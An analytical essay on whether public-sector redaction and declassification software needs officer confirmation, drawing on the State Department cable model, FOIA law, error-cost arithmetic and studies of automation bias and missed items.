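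The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and FOIA processing is not among them. Adam Marshall, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls this a mistake. He would judge each part of FOIA work by the probability and severity of harm. He considers acknowledging a request or removing duplicates low-risk, because AI does these tasks well and errors have minor consequences, but he considers the decisions at the core of FOIA high-risk. He also wants agencies to test whether a tool leads them to release more non-exempt information, and to release it faster.

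The Department of Homeland Security lists its planned redaction tool as not high-impact. The memo's omission of FOIA did not force that choice, since an agency can find that an unlisted use meets the general definition. The natural defence is that an employee will review the suggestions, so the software's output is not the principal basis for withholding anything, but this assumes that the review is effective, which is partly what testing ought to establish. An agency could then avoid the tests by promising an untested review. Marshall has the better argument on redaction, at least where the software proposes to withhold more than standard personal details.

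The case of RelativityOne, the document-review software at Customs and Border Protection, suggests that the high-impact label can also depend on how an agency describes a tool. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that the department's AI inventory omits the software's ability to code documents as relevant or irrelevant on its own. He argued that this ability is the one most likely to trigger a high-impact review. The inventory does not record whether the department considers the tool high-impact.

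#### Giving reasons for every redaction

FOIA requires more of the reviewer than the memo does. An agency must release any "reasonably segregable" part of a record, meaning whatever it can sensibly separate from the exempt material. It cannot withhold an entire ten-page record just because two paragraphs are sensitive. It must normally mark each deletion with the exemption it relies on. For most exemptions, it may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects.

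Software can suggest an exemption label, but foreseeing harm requires knowing what would happen if the information were released. Releasing a draft policy, for example, may do no harm once the final version is public. If a requester sues, the agency has to justify its withholding to a judge who considers the matter afresh, often using a Vaughn index, a list that explains each redaction, supported by an official's sworn statement. A table of recommendations from Sunshine Week, compiled with Google's NotebookLM, includes having AI create this index. Software could reasonably draft it, but an official who swears to a reason should be able to defend it.

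British authorities must explain refusals too, and some of their reasoning is hard to split into the separate suggestions a tool makes. Under qualified exemptions, an authority must weigh the public interest in withholding information against the public interest in releasing it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that if several such exemptions cover the same information, the authority may weigh the interests behind them together. The ICO's *FOI guidance on the public interest test updated following Supreme Court ruling* announced revised guidance on this, including what to tell the applicant. A tool that attaches one exemption and one confidence score to each passage leaves all of this weighing to the officer. Planning forms rarely raise the problem, because they are mostly redacted to remove personal details.

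### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal administrative decisions. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so it largely avoids the argument over "solely" automated decisions. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels.

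| Level | Expected impact | How lasting | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Software may decide |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software may decide |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

This is a more useful model for a council than the British test because it starts from the consequences of an error. A wrong date in a planning register would clearly belong at level I. The phone number fits less well, because publishing it is irreversible but usually does little harm, and the scale pairs lasting effects with serious ones. The home address is even harder to place, because publishing it could be trivial for one applicant and catastrophic for another. A single level for the whole tool would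 hide these differences, so a council borrowing the idea should rate metadata and redaction separately.

### Does confirmation keep the authority accountable?

The council is the data controller, which means that it decides why and how to use the applicant's details. If it unlawfully publishes her home address, it answers for the breach whether or not an officer clicked "confirm", and she can complain to the ICO and claim compensation for any damage. The common argument that confirmation keeps accountability with the public body is therefore wrong if taken literally. In *AdTech 3.0*, which is about advertising, the ICO applies the general principle that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by having an AI system do the work. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports a similar position on AI agents, and an expectation that organisations set approval thresholds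 in proportion to the risk.

A council cannot pass responsibility to its supplier. In a 2020 case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, the manufacturer had refused to reveal details needed to test the software for bias, citing commercial confidentiality. According to Shoosmiths, the Court of Appeal held that this refusal did not relieve the police of their own equality duty, which they could not delegate. A council could face the same difficulty with redaction software, given the evidence that such tools make more errors on some ethnic groups' names. Confirming suggestions one by one would not meet a duty to find out whether the tool has that bias.

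A stronger legal argument for confirmation is that common law limits a public body's freedom to delegate powers that Parliament gave it. Shoosmiths expects this to bear directly on human review. A requester could argue that an unreviewed refusal is unlawful because nobody with the power to refuse made the decision. That argument would be much weaker if an authorised officer had considered the passage and confirmed the redaction.

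Otherwise, the benefits of confirmation are practical. One is evidence that the council took care. Data protection law requires the council to be able to show that it complied, and an audit log of each officer's choices helps. But an applicant's lawyer can also use the log against the council if it shows, for example, that an officer accepted 40 suggestions in 40 seconds. Shoosmiths reads the UK GDPR as implying an active duty to train reviewers and check the quality of their work, and suggests that a flawed review could technically satisfy the automated-decision rules yet still breach the wider duty of accountability.

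Confirmation can also give the authority an officer who can give reasons for a redaction. This matters much more for a paragraph of internal advice than for a phone number, whose removal anyone can explain. If the authority had auto-approved the redaction of the advice, it would have to work out its reasons after the requester complained. An officer who confirmed the redaction can help only if she formed a view at the time.

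Confirmation is most valuable as a chance to correct an error before release, but the officer needs enough time to use it. If a council gives her 300 suggestions to clear in an afternoon and a home address is released, her name will be in the log, but the council will still have to explain why it thought that was an adequate check.

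## Deciding whether a suggestion may take effect without an officer

An officer with 300 suggestions to review in one afternoon can't think properly about each of them, and some hardly need it. If the software has found a phone number in the box marked "phone number", her confirmation adds very little. The council might do better to let that redaction take effect without her and have her spend the time elsewhere. But it is hard to tell which suggestions need so little review.

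### Weighing an error against a check

The basic rule compares two costs. A suggestion can take effect without an officer if the loss she would prevent by checking it is smaller than the cost of the check:

chance of error × cost of the error × share of errors she would catch < cost of the check

If the model is well calibrated, the chance of error is one minus the confidence score. The formula also includes the share of errors the officer would catch, because a check prevents a loss only when she notices the mistake.

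Suppose an officer's time costs £20 an hour, she spends five seconds checking each suggestion, and she catches 70% of the wrong ones. Each check then costs about 2.8p. (All the costs in this example are invented.) On the barn application, the software suggests removing a phone number with a score of 0.99. This could be a mistake if, for example, the number is a planning agent's office line that the council normally publishes. Someone would then have to ask for the number and an officer would have to restore it, at a cost of £2. A check would save 0.01 × £2 × 0.7, or 1.4p on average. That is less than the 2.8p it costs, so the redaction can go through without one.

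The suggestion to remove the barn's address has a score of 0.91, and without the address neighbours can't tell where the barn is. If removing it by mistake costs £10 in complaints and staff time, an officer's check saves 63p on average, more than 20 times its cost, so the officer should look at the suggestion.

The same formula gives the threshold. Suggestions whose errors cost £2 can take effect without an officer at scores above 0.98, while those whose errors cost £10 need a score above 0.996. A threshold of 0.9 would be right only if an error cost no more than about 40p. A council therefore needs different thresholds for different kinds of detail.

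Under this formula, a council with careless officers would auto-approve more suggestions. If the officer caught only 30% of wrong suggestions, for example, the threshold for a £2 error would fall to about 0.95. The arithmetic is correct, because a check that catches few errors is rarely worth paying for. But where errors are expensive, the sensible response is to improve the check.

Poor calibration can make the rule give the wrong answer. If suggestions with scores near 0.99 are right only 95% of the time, checking the phone number is worth 7p and the council is skipping a check it should make. A council that used Howard's untested scores in this formula would not know whether the answer was right.

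Good calibration on average isn't enough either, because a model could still be overconfident on names associated with Black and Asian people, which masking tools are known to get wrong more often. Those applicants would then suffer more of the unchecked mistakes.

### Missed items

When a redaction suggestion is wrong, the council blacks out something it should have published. Leaks mostly come from missed items, such as the barn applicant's signature, and the formula doesn't cover those because they have no score.

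Auto-approval can prevent a few leaks. Howard redacts a detail only after the officer confirms the redaction, so a phone number she never reviews stays on the form. Applying that redaction automatically would protect the applicant.

To see how much missed items matter, suppose that the software has a recall of 0.96, which is within the range of Howard's test results, and that each document contains eight personal details to remove. If misses are independent, the software finds all eight in 0.96⁸, or about 72%, of documents. The other 28% leak at least one detail if nobody reads them. An officer who reads the pages reduces this, but how far depends on how many of the misses she catches:

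| Share of misses that officers catch | Chance that a given detail leaks | Documents that leak at least one detail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 28% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 70% | 1.2% | 9% |

Even the best of these results, 9%, is bad, because a council that publishes 5,000 such documents a year would leak something from about 460 of them.

In practice, misses cluster, because a faint or crooked scan can cause the software to miss several details at once. In the extreme case, where the software finds either all eight details or none, only 4% of documents leak, but each of those leaks all eight details. If nine in ten of a council's documents are clean, with a recall of 0.99, and the rest are bad scans, with a recall of 0.69, average recall is still 0.96, but about 16% of documents leak.

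All these cases have 32 missed details per hundred documents before any human check, but clustering makes them easier to find. In the last example, bad scans account for more than half of the leaking documents, and a council can identify a bad scan without relying on the model's confidence.

Clustering also makes the figures in the table's last two rows optimistic. They are calculated as if the officer were equally likely to catch every miss, but a signature too faint for the software to detect may also be too faint for her to see.

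### The State Department's cables

The best-documented case of auto-approval in this field is the US State Department's review of its old cables, the formal messages between the department and its embassies. Under an executive order, classified records of lasting value become public after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to exempt them. Reviewers used to go through the cables by hand, marking each one to be declassified or kept secret. At a public meeting recorded in OGIS's *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), Eric Stein, the official then responsible for the work, said that reviewers declassified 98 to 99% of what they read, and he wondered why the department was putting so much labour into it.

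The department trained a model on its reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. At first the model was only 50 or 60% accurate, and some of its oddest errors came from the way the data was structured. The team then improved the model and tested it on about 78,000 cables from 1997 that people had also reviewed.

The model gives each cable a score from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means the cable resembles those that reviewers declassified, and a score near 1 means it resembles those they exempted. The department set two thresholds. The model labels a cable "declassify" if it scores below 0.10 and "exempt" if it scores above 0.90. All other cables go to a reviewer.

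Jeffery Charlston, who ran the review programme, reported the 1997 test in Perspectives on History (2023). The model's confident declassifications were correct 99.29% of the time, but its confident exemptions were correct only 81.43% of the time. He describes the model's caution in favour of exemption as deliberate, and a reviewer was to check every exemption anyway.

The department then used the model on all 121,536 classified cables from 1998, which took 20 minutes of computing. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024) report in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* that reviewers then checked a random sample of the model's confident declassifications and all its confident exemptions. The team used the results to retrain the model, ran it again and had reviewers do a second check.

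| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently declassify | 60% (72,891 cables) | 91% |
| Confidently exempt | 1% (1,427 cables) | 1% |
| Unsure | 39% (47,218 cables) | 8% |
| Reviewers' agreement with declassifications | 99.9% of 1,587 checked | 99.5% of 2,037 checked |
| Reviewers' agreement with exemptions | 86.9% of 1,427 checked | 58.1% of 405 checked |

The team had expected 85% agreement on exemptions in the second check, but agreement fell to 58.1%. Stehle and colleagues attribute the fall to reviewers misinterpreting the declassification guidance. They say the department resolved the problem by going over the policy with the reviewers again, but they give no later agreement figure.

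Reviewers decided about 20% of the cables, including every exemption. The department accepted the model's prediction to declassify the other 80%, about 97,000 cables. Stehle and colleagues estimate that this saved more than 80% of the time a full review would have taken. According to Federal News Network, the model cost about $400,000 to develop and train.

Reviewers looked at only a sample of the high-confidence declassifications, so most of these cables were auto-approved, even though Charlston wrote that human experts would keep exercising "final judgment".

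The department automated the decision to release cables, which it can't reverse once they are published. It could still release a wrongly withheld cable later. The choice is still defensible because nearly all the cables are harmless after 25 years and the executive order already makes release the default. There were also so few confident exemptions that checking them all took little effort. Stein also described a final scrub for personal and other protected information before the cables go online.

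A council can't copy this design unchanged for redaction. The State Department's model scores every cable, so a sensitive cable that it wrongly scores as harmless goes into the "declassify" pile, where a random check can find it. Redaction software doesn't score the words it leaves alone, so a council would have to sample whole pages to find what it missed. The cables also needed very little redaction because they contain little personal correspondence, so the programme offers little evidence on finding phone numbers and signatures.

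#### How much the agreement figures prove

Reviewers declassify 98 to 99% of cables, so a rule that declassified every cable unread would agree with them 98 to 99% of the time. The model reduced the disagreement rate from 1 or 2% to between 0.1 and 0.5%. That gain is worth having, but it is much smaller than the 99.9% agreement figure suggests.

The second run also deserves some suspicion. The share of cables that the model confidently declassified rose from 60% to 91%, and the added cables were ones on which its confidence had previously been low. If the original 60% kept their disagreement rate of 0.1%, and the second sample covered old and new cables alike, the added cables would have had a disagreement rate of about 1.3%, close to the share of all cables that reviewers exempt. This estimate is rough because it rests on about a dozen disagreements, but it suggests that the model added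 little on the harder cables.

A more basic problem is that these figures are calculated as if the reviewers were always right. Stein acknowledged that the team had assumed the earlier human reviews "were perfect, which is of course a risk". The second check then showed that reviewers could misread their guidance on a large scale. If they had made the same mistake in the decisions used for training, the model would have learned it and agreement would still have been high. Stehle and colleagues also don't say whether the reviewers could see the model's answer when they checked it. If they could, they may sometimes have agreed out of deference.

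In a presentation, History Lab (2025), a research project that builds tools for studying declassified records, claims 93% accuracy in predicting whether a document is classified. It also uses its models to find documents that officials have kept secret unnecessarily. A disagreement between the model and an official therefore counts as an error when the goal is to predict classification but as a discovery when the goal is to find unnecessary secrecy, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate the two.

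Agreement rates also count every mistake equally. If the 0.5% disagreement rate holds for the 97,000 cables, a reviewer would have decided about 490 of them differently. Suppose a review takes two minutes at $50 an hour, or about $1.67 a cable, and reviewers catch every error. By the cost rule, accepting the predictions then makes sense only if the average mistake costs less than about $330. Most mistakes about routine cables from 1998 probably cost nothing. But a mistake about one cable that identifies a living informant could easily outweigh the whole saving, and a sample of 2,000 is unlikely to include that cable.

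At the 2023 meeting, Jason Baron, a University of Maryland professor who supports using machine learning for this work, raised the same worry. He pointed out that 98% accuracy on a million documents means 20,000 errors, and asked what would happen when one of them became a newspaper story. Stein asked whether the department should release nothing instead, and admitted he had no great answer.

A panel described in the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025) warned that even "six sigma" accuracy, a manufacturing standard of about 3.4 defects per million, could leave thousands of errors a year. This is true only at enormous volumes, such as those of the State Department's archive, which takes in over two million records a day and would have about 2,500 errors a year at that rate. The model's 0.5% disagreement rate equals 5,000 per million.

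#### What has happened since

The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that the model had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024. According to the department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025), which still calls the project a pilot, reviewers used the model on cables from 1999 during 2024. The department does not appear to have published agreement figures for cables from any year after 1998.

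Newer figures would be useful because a good result on one year's cables may not hold for later years. World events bring new topics, and a subject that was harmless last year can become sensitive again. Other records are harder than cables, which have a standard format. Stein expected the model to start failing on emails with several kinds of attachment. The model was also poor at recognising information that belonged to other agencies and that they must review themselves.

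### Which tasks can do without confirmation

The cost rule needs a cost for each kind of error, which councils will rarely have. They can instead ask whether a mistake can be undone and how much judgment the decision takes. The defaults in this table are suggestions based on those two questions.

| Task | Can the authority undo a mistake? | Judgment needed | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
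| Recording a document's date | Yes, easily | Little | Auto-approve at high scores |
| Tagging an email so that searches skip it | Only if someone notices | Some | Auto-approve, but sample the skipped emails |
| Blacking out a phone number | Yes, if the original survives | Little | Auto-approve at high scores |
| Blacking out an address | Yes, if the original survives | Some | Officer confirms |
| Publishing the rest of the page | No | Some | Officer reads the page |
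| Withholding policy advice | Yes, but often only after an appeal | A lot | Officer decides |

The fifth row, publishing the rest of the page, is the only irreversible action in the table, and the software makes no suggestion about it. Councils could easily overlook it because it doesn't look like a separate decision.

#### Metadata

Auto-approval suits metadata best, and very large archives have no alternative. The OGIS transcript describes the State Department's electronic archive, which adds more than 70 pieces of metadata to help people search. With two million new records a day, spending five seconds checking each one would take about 350 people working full time.

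A council can choose whether to have an officer check suggestions when errors can be corrected later, but corrections still cost money. Howard scored 0.88 on F1 for document dates. If that means about 12% of its dates are wrong, and each wrong date costs 50p to correct, checking a date costs 2.8p and saves 4.2p on average. Auto-approving every date would therefore cost more than checking them all. The council could still auto-approve dates with confidence scores above about 0.92, if the scores are well calibrated.

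Some metadata also affects what the public sees. According to the State Department, its archive uses machine learning to tag emails as "personal" or "news clippings" so that FOIA searches can leave them out. This saves reviewers a lot of reading, but an official email tagged as personal may never reach the person who asked for it. Neither the requester nor the reviewer would have reason to look for the mistake.

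Bad metadata can also cause errors in other software. Stein's team found that the declassification model was giving strange results on cables that looked fine to release, and traced the problem to records from the late 1990s, in which the names of embassies and other posts needed cleaning up. A wrong entry may do little harm in a register that people read, but considerably more if another model uses it to decide what to release.

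#### Personal details

Phone numbers and email addresses have a regular structure, and most authorities have a clear policy on removing them. Stein said in 2023 that software already worked well on email accounts, names and some other private data. If the council keeps the original document, it can restore a detail removed by mistake.

Addresses need more care because the software has to distinguish the applicant's home address from the barn's. It is worth having an officer do this, since it takes only a few seconds.

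#### Policy advice

Exemption 5 of the US FOIA protects, among other things, advice and recommendations that officials exchange before the government makes a decision. This protection, called the deliberative process privilege, is meant to let officials speak frankly. Advice is harder to recognise than a phone number because whether a sentence counts as advice depends on its context. "The scheme costs $2 million a year" is a fact in a published budget, but in a private memo listing programmes to cut, it may reveal what the writer recommended.

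Baron had studied the problem with Sayed and Oard, using papers from the Clinton White House. He told the 2023 meeting that machine-learning methods were about 70% accurate at separating documents that contained material covered by the exemption from those that did not. That accuracy may be enough to help a reviewer decide where to start, but it is not nearly enough to redact a paragraph without review.

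In *Improving Automated Detection of FOIA Deliberative Process Privilege Content*, Giannella, Branting and colleagues (2024) worked with Baron to improve on earlier classifiers, which relied on counts of the words in each paragraph. Adding more complex language features significantly improved the results. BERT, a 2018 language model that represents words in context, did better still.

Today's language models are much more capable than BERT and would probably label the same paragraphs more accurately. But an agency can't withhold a paragraph based on its label alone, because it must also foresee harm from releasing it. The labels are also judgments that people could dispute, so a perfect score would mean only that the model's labels matched those people had assigned.

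Stein said the State Department's technology was not yet ready to apply redactions. He recognised the public's fear that agencies would use a model to apply Exemption 5 to everything, and said the department didn't want that either. Lauren Harper of the National Security Archive, a group of historians who request government records, suggested a partial remedy when she asked whether the department's FOIA tools could learn from decisions that requesters had contested, including those an agency had changed on appeal. Stein said they did not yet, but that it was a great idea. Learning from these decisions would at least expose the model to cases where the agency's first answer was wrong.

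### Over-redaction as a cost

Civil-liberties groups worry that agencies will give too little weight to over-redaction when they automate. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who expects AI to copy agencies' past habits, told FedScoop that automating redactions "almost guarantees" that Homeland Security will redact too much. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) accepted that AI might help find documents, but argued that redaction is a nuanced legal question that AI isn't ready for.

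The State Department's figures partly support them. In the first check of the 1998 cables, reviewers disagreed with 13.1% of the model's confident exemptions, or about 187 cables. If those exemptions had taken effect automatically, the cables would have stayed secret, and historians could not have known that a reviewer would have released them. "Almost guarantees" is too strong, though, because the problem depends on whether an agency automates releases or redactions. The department let the model decide alone only when the answer was "declassify", so automation made release faster.

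Agencies can easily underestimate the harm of over-redaction because the people it affects can't see what they are missing. They usually don't complain about a paragraph that an agency needlessly blacked out, whereas a leaked home address leads to a complaint and perhaps press coverage. If the agency counts only the errors it hears about when it sets its approval rule, it will give over-redaction almost no weight and approve far too many redactions. Training the next model on those redactions would make the problem worse.

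### The case for auto-approval

One argument for letting more suggestions take effect without an officer is delay, because records stay secret until someone has time to review them. Charlston wrote that the State Department could review at most about eight million pages a year, or just over a terabyte of data. The Obama Presidential Library holds 250 terabytes of digital records, and if only a tenth of that needed the department's review, the work would take more than 20 years. The number of cables due for review each year was set to grow from over 100,000 to more than 650,000 by 2030.

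FOIA offices are under similar pressure, with fewer staff and longer backlogs. In its 2026 report, OGIS says 18.6% of agencies surveyed in early 2025 were using AI or machine learning in FOIA work. It encourages the rest to explore the technology but says AI can't substitute for professional judgment about exemptions and foreseeable harm.

This argument works for old cables, because nobody could read them all and nearly all are harmless. It is much weaker for a council's planning forms. At Howard's median of 35 seconds a document, handling one form for each of the pilot councils' 17,500 applications would take about 170 hours a year, shared among four councils. That median comes from a controlled test, but the councils could manage the work even if the real figure were several times higher.

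It is also uncertain how much auto-approval would shorten a FOIA backlog. The State Department reports that requests in litigation are about 1% of its total but take up roughly 90% of its reviewers' resources. Faster redaction for routine requests would free only part of the remaining 10%. However, most of those lawsuits are about missed deadlines, so faster answers could prevent some of them, though careless redactions would give requesters new grounds to sue.

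A second argument for auto-approval is that people make mistakes too, as the reviewers who misread their guidance did, so it is unfair to compare software with a perfect officer. The software also improved on the department's old keyword searches, which could match an acronym inside an unrelated word or find "Eric Stein" but miss a reference to him by his title.

This is a good reason to measure the officer and the software together, but a poor reason to remove the officer. The department discovered its reviewers' mistake only because people checked the model's answers, and the misunderstanding might have continued if it had accepted the exemptions unchecked. Software errors can also spread further, because a fault in a model can affect every similar cable in the collection, while a tired reviewer affects only the cables she reviews.

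The third argument is that detectors keep getting better, as Howard's lead over older methods suggests. If recall rose from 0.96 to 0.99, the share of eight-detail documents with a leak before human review would fall from 28% to about 8%.

But that improvement comes from finding more details, and the council gets it whether or not officers confirm the suggestions. Without a human reader, recall would have to reach about 99.9% for every kind of detail to bring leaks below 1% of documents. Howard's recall for signatures was 92%. Better detectors may justify spending less time on the suggestions, but the council should keep reading pages until it has shown on its own documents that the software misses almost nothing.

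The most persuasive argument for letting suggestions take effect without an officer is that confirming them uses up the officer's attention. One analyst would need 207 hours to confirm every redaction in the HHS run, which is enough time to spend nearly a minute reading each of its 13,089 pages. If most of the suggestions are obvious, the analyst would protect more people by reading the pages for missed items than by clicking "accept" 148,813 times.

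Auto-approving routine details such as phone numbers is right, provided that officers spend the time saved reading the rest of the form. The State Department lists freeing reviewers "to focus on other initiatives" among its results, which was reasonable when nearly every cable was harmless. If a council auto-approves phone numbers and then gives the officer twice as many forms, it saves money, but nobody checks whether the forms are signed.

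## How well officers catch the software's errors

An officer who has time to read the page still has to notice what is wrong with it. On the barn application, she could accept the suggestion to remove the barn's address, which the neighbours need, or overlook the signature, which the software never suggested removing. Researchers who study automation call it an error of commission when someone accepts bad advice, and an error of omission when someone overlooks something because the machine gave no warning.

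A list of detected details helps the officer catch errors of commission. The barn's address is on the list, so she only has to decide whether it should be there. The list doesn't help her find the signature, which isn't on it, and may make her less likely to find it. She had to read the whole form before the software was introduced, but now she can check four suggestions and feel that she has finished.

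### An experiment with government documents

The closest evidence comes from McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*. They recruited eight people who had a background in politics or international relations and knew the UK's freedom-of-information law. None was a professional reviewer. After an hour's training and some practice, each participant reviewed 60 real government documents, highlighting any personal information and any text that could damage international relations. The work took each of them 15 to 19 hours.

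The documents came in three batches of 20, each with five sensitive documents. One batch had no verdicts. In the other two, a panel above each document showed a simulated tool's verdict of "sensitive" or "not sensitive". In one of these batches, the tool was about as accurate as real classifiers of the time, and in the other, every verdict was correct. The participants knew that the tool could be wrong, but not how often.

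| | No tool | Imperfect tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents the tool identified | – | 60% | 100% |
| Sensitive documents the reviewers identified | 33% | 58% | 85% |
| Harmless documents the tool cleared | – | 80% | 100% |
| Harmless documents the reviewers cleared | 68% | 80% | 77% |
| Reviewing speed, words per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

Without the tool, the reviewers did no better than chance. They marked 33% of the sensitive documents as sensitive, but also 32% of the harmless ones. One reviewer found none of the five sensitive documents. The imperfect tool made the reviewers much more accurate and 72% faster.

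But the reviewers with the imperfect tool did about as well as the tool would have done alone. They made 40 judgments on sensitive documents and got 23 right. If they had accepted every verdict unread, they would have got 24 right, so their checking didn't increase the number of sensitive documents found. These totals don't show whether they caught some documents that the tool missed and rejected some of its correct warnings.

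Even with the perfect tool, the reviewers missed 15% of the sensitive documents and marked 23% of the harmless ones as sensitive. Some may have rejected correct warnings because they couldn't find the passages that caused them. Howard's list gives the exact words proposed for removal, so its officers should have less trouble finding them.

The study is small and tested each version of the tool on a different set of 20 documents, so part of the improvement could be due to easier documents. The right answers are also debatable, because a single expert decided whether each document was sensitive. In an earlier test of 150 documents, pairs of experts agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Planning officers should be far better at spotting phone numbers than these participants were at judging diplomatic harm.

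#### Do confidence scores help?

The panel also showed a confidence score, similar to the one on Howard's screen. The researchers assigned these scores at random and checked only that they looked credible, so a high score was no reason to trust a verdict.

Reviewers tended to agree with the tool more when its score was higher, but the evidence for this is weak. *A Framework for Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, 2019), an earlier account of the same experiment, reported that agreement was significantly higher at high confidence than at medium confidence. The later paper found a significant effect overall, but no significant difference between any two levels after correcting for multiple comparisons. With eight participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

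Reviewers worked about 95 words a minute faster when they agreed with the tool. Agreement may have made them less careful, or they may have agreed more often on documents that were easy to judge. A council whose officers speed up after it buys software will find it just as hard to work out why.

#### What happens when the software marks nothing

McDonald and colleagues gave reviewers a verdict on the whole document, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an incomplete list. Breast-cancer screening offers a better test because some screening software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and leaves the rest unmarked, as Howard does on a form.

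For *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave specialists a set of mammograms that included many the software had got wrong. When the software had failed to mark a cancer, specialists who saw its output found the cancer about half as often as a similar group who worked without it, apparently because the lack of a mark reassured them.

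This is the main danger for the barn applicant's signature. The comparison isn't exact, because a tumour on a mammogram can be ambiguous even to an expert who looks straight at it. Anyone can recognise a signature, but the officer still has to look at that part of the document.

### What people miss without software

Officers also miss things when they work alone, so it is unfair to compare an officer using software with one who never makes mistakes. Some of the best figures on how much people miss on their own come from hospitals, where staff remove names, dates and other identifying details from medical notes before researchers use them.

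In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (2025), clinicians marked the identifying words in medical records by hand. Their recall, measured against a colleague's work, was 98.6%. Every discrepancy was a word that one clinician hadn't noticed, and once someone pointed it out, they all agreed on whether it was identifying. The true miss rate is probably higher than 1.4%, because this comparison doesn't count words that both clinicians overlooked.

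Software can find some identifying details that people miss. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* (2025) reports that language models found such details in 65, or about 3%, of 2,066 emergency-department notes that human annotators had classed as free of them. One of the models failed to properly clean 63 of the 3,000 notes in the full test set, most often because it left in the name of a care facility or a town. A person and a model can therefore each catch some of the other's mistakes, as long as the person still checks the notes.

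High agreement between reviewers can hide many missed details. *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)* (2020), which tests a tool for removing identifying information from medical notes, reports that two rounds of human annotation agreed on more than 99.99% of words. Yet the second annotator found an average of 39 more identifying words per 500 notes, or about one in every 13 notes. Agreement was high because nearly all the words in a medical note don't identify anyone, and people rarely disagree about those.

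People can also find what Philter misses. In *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes* (2022), two eye doctors reread 480 notes that the tool had de-identified and found ten identifying details still in them. Seven were names of private clinics, one was an address, and two were mistyped dates, such as "1//2019". The doctors did not correct the tool's needless redactions, which averaged about six words a note. That was reasonable for a research dataset, but a public body that checked only for leaks would withhold information the public is entitled to see.

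These reviewers worked carefully, often in several rounds, and an officer with a queue of forms would probably miss more. They were also looking for details that are easy to classify once noticed. The reviewers of government documents had a harder job, because they had to decide whether releasing a passage would do harm. A second reader is a good way to catch an overlooked phone number, but if two officers disagree about whether a sentence would damage relations with France, they need better guidance or someone with the authority to decide.

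### Do public officials defer to software?

The best-known experiments on public-sector decisions didn't find that officials trust an algorithm more than a person. If officials generally deferred to software, they would accept more of its wrong suggestions and more often assume that nothing was wrong when it flagged nothing. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants received a prediction about a teacher from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it.

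The researchers tested for automation bias by checking whether people followed the algorithm more than the expert. People didn't do so in any of the experiments, including one with 1,345 civil servants. However, the result would have been the same if they had followed both blindly. The participants also had the contrary evidence in front of them, whereas an officer has to search the page for a signature the software missed. The findings therefore offer some reassurance that officers will catch wrong suggestions, but very little that they will notice missed items.

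The second experiment, with 904 participants, did find selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest they had become more alert after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it, since every civil servant took part after the scandal.

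A similar bias could affect redaction if the software's suggestion fits what the officer already wants to do. Natarajan and colleagues warn that people's trust in a system may reflect their confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports their existing view. An officer who thinks a memo would embarrass her department may readily accept a suggestion that it is exempt advice, but check a suggestion to release it much more carefully. Although she would be using her own judgment in both cases, the result would still be over-redaction.

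More recent experiments are less reassuring about human oversight. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that was fair, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Discrimination may be invisible in any single recommendation. An officer would have the same problem with a redaction tool that missed more Asian names than English ones, because each miss would look like an isolated error.

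Training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received sound advice from a chatbot on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85% with the sound advice and 73% with the flawed advice. The doctors caught some of the errors, but not all of them. Few of the British authorities in Chen's survey reported any redaction training, so most could start by providing it.

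### Why better software can mean less careful checking

Most of these experiments include many errors, so participants have regular reminders that the software can be wrong. An officer with a good tool may go days without seeing a detail it missed, and research on visual search suggests that this will make her worse at spotting the next one.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they report a find.

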